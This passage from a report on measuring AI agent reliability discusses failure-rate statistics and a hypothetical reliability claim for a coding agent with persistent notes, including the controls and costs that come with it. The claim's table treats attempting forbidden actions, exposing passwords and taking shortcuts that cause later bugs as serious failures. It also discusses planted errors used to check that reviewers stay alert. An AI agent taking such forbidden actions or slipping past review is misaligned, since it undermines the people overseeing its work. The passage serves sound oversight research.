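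A claim about failures per hour needs records of both failures and hours of use, from runs as long as the period claimed. Thirty one-day runs cannot replace one 30-day run if the agent's surroundings change during the month. Failures also tend to cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed how often self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between late 2017 and late 2019. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Once the researchers allowed for this extra variation, they could not distinguish the fall from zero. Cruise's fall of 7% a month remained clear. For agents, failures could be counted per hour of work or per tool call instead of per mile.

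To claim a long-run rate, an assessor needs a frozen agent and evidence that the loop settles well before the deployment ends, whatever state it starts in. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of questions without clearing the conversation. They fitted a model in which an unobserved state of the conversation affects the chance of success. Allowing for several such states improved predictions for Claude on reading questions and for GPT-5.2 on programming. This is some evidence that reliability depends on a session's history.

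Their model assumes that the chances of moving between states stay constant and that tasks arrive independently of the state. The second assumption can greatly affect the failure rate calculated for an agent. Suppose an agent's notes are disorganized 10% of the time, 10% of its tasks are hard, and it fails only on hard tasks that arrive while its notes are disorganized, and on half of those. If the disorganized notes and the hard tasks are independent, it fails 0.5% of all tasks. If the disorganized notes cause the hard tasks, so that the two always coincide, it fails 5%.

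To state a bound that holds over a set of profiles, the assessor needs tests of every kind of task and a limit on each kind's share of demands. Tunctürk and colleagues first assumed that chemicals with a single hazard statement made up 20% of demands, then let that share vary from 5% to 35%. Their upper bound rose only from 6.2% to about 6.7%, so the small number of tests mattered more than the uncertainty about the mix of demands.

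In a closed loop, somebody also has to enforce the limit on each share. The researchers sorted chemicals by the number of hazard statements in the official record, but that number is part of the answer the system has to find. A company that wanted to send some requests to people would need a feature it could see in advance, and the researchers suggest molecular size.

### A claim for a coding agent with persistent memory

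*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) contains a sample claim for a coding agent. The paper is a working draft associated with MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. Under the claim, the agent may read code, run tests and open pull requests (proposed changes for a person to review), but may not merge the changes, deploy software or read secrets such as passwords. The claim lasts one month, or until a material change to the model, tools or controls, and does not include a failure rate.

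The following hypothetical claim adds a failure rate and persistent memory.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1% of runs contain a serious failure |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Unit | One run of 20 tasks in one repository over four weeks, with the agent's notes kept throughout |
| Serious failure | The agent proposes a change that would lose data, expose a password or break a working feature; attempts a forbidden action; or hands back more than four tasks |
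| Judge | Hidden tests and two experienced reviewers |
| Permitted actions | Read code, run tests, edit a separate copy of the code, open pull requests, keep up to 200 lines of notes |
| Forbidden actions | Merge or deploy changes, alter permissions, read passwords, exchange notes with other agents |
| Starting state | A recorded set of approved notes and a repository similar to those in the tests |
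| Requests | A sample of the company's usual requests, plus bug reports and follow-up work that the agent's own code causes |
| Copies | Ten, each with its own repository and notes |
| Duration | Four weeks, after which the claim ends and the notes return to the approved version |
| Triggers for reassessment | A serious failure; a new model, tool, instruction or permission; code more complex than any in the tests; reviewers catching fewer than 90% of planted errors |

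The unit is a whole run so that an early shortcut and the trouble it causes later are part of the same demand. To reach 95% confidence, the company needs 299 independent test runs (5,980 tasks) without a serious failure. If it decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs 473 runs.

Testing the agent on a fixed list of requests would leave out the feedback. Testers need real or simulated colleagues who use the agent's code, report its bugs and ask for follow-up work. Simulated colleagues can answer at once, which would shorten a four-week run considerably.

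Reviewers' growing trust in the agent is harder to reproduce in a few hours. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless proposal, blocking it before it takes effect, and recording whether the reviewer notices. The last trigger in the table relies on these tests.

With ten copies, the probability that at least one fails during the four weeks is at most 10%, whether or not their failures are independent. If the copies always fail together, the probability that all ten fail at once could be as high as 1%.

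The claim ends after four weeks because returning the notes to their approved version is only a partial reset. As *CoReMem* (2026) observes, when an agent reads its memory, the repository is in whatever state the last task left it. After four weeks, it contains four weeks of the agent's code. To renew the claim, the company needs test runs that start from repositories with a similar amount of agent-written code.

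### What limits on the agent save and cost

Suppose the company switches the notes off and has people tidy the agent's code after every task. Each task can then count as a separate demand. The limit of 1% for 20 tasks becomes about 0.05% per task, and supporting that with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 tasks without a failure, nearly the same number as before. However, the company no longer has to reproduce the agent's history, so it can test tasks in any order without simulating weeks of follow-up work. The results also remain useful in the second month if the tidying works.

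A less drastic limit is to freeze the notes. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) builds an agent's memory from past tasks in chronological order, then starts each test from a fixed repository with the memory frozen. A company could do the same by letting the agent read its notes but not change them, and having people approve additions once a month. The agent would still benefit from older experience, and a mistaken note could not affect later tasks until somebody approved it. Each approved set of notes would count as a new version, much as Pan and colleagues recommend for self-updates.

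How much usefulness the agent loses has to be measured. *VibeMemBench* (2026) does this by running the same agent on the same coding task with the same tools and budget, changing only the memory. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) made a similar comparison with a small Gemma 4 model on 98 tasks. The model solved 47 when reminded of its last finding and 48 without the reminder. About a fifth of the tasks changed outcome between two identical runs, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 12 percentage points or more. Detecting a 3-point gain would take roughly 16 times as many tasks. The experiment also tested a reminder rather than notes the agent wrote itself, so a company can learn little from the result about how much usefulness its own agent would lose.

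Limiting where the agent works can strengthen a claim without extra tests. Suppose the agent passes 6,000 separate test tasks, 10% of which involve code it wrote earlier. If that share is the same in use, the tests support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.05%, with 95% confidence. If the share could rise to 100%, Bishop and Povyakalo's bound rises to 0.5%. A rule that caps the share at 20% keeps the bound at 0.1%, provided the failure rate within each kind of task stays the same.

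As the agent writes more of the code, the cap leaves more tasks for people to do. If 50 of the company's next 100 tasks involve agent-written code, the agent can take only 12 of them, plus the 50 other tasks. People have to do the remaining 38.

Requiring a person to merge every change keeps the agent from damaging the main code directly, but it takes reviewers' time. Hsu and colleagues report that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week after human review. At ten minutes each, that would take about 217 hours a week, the work of more than five full-time reviewers. If the reviewers came to approve everything automatically, their reviews would provide little protection, and Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.
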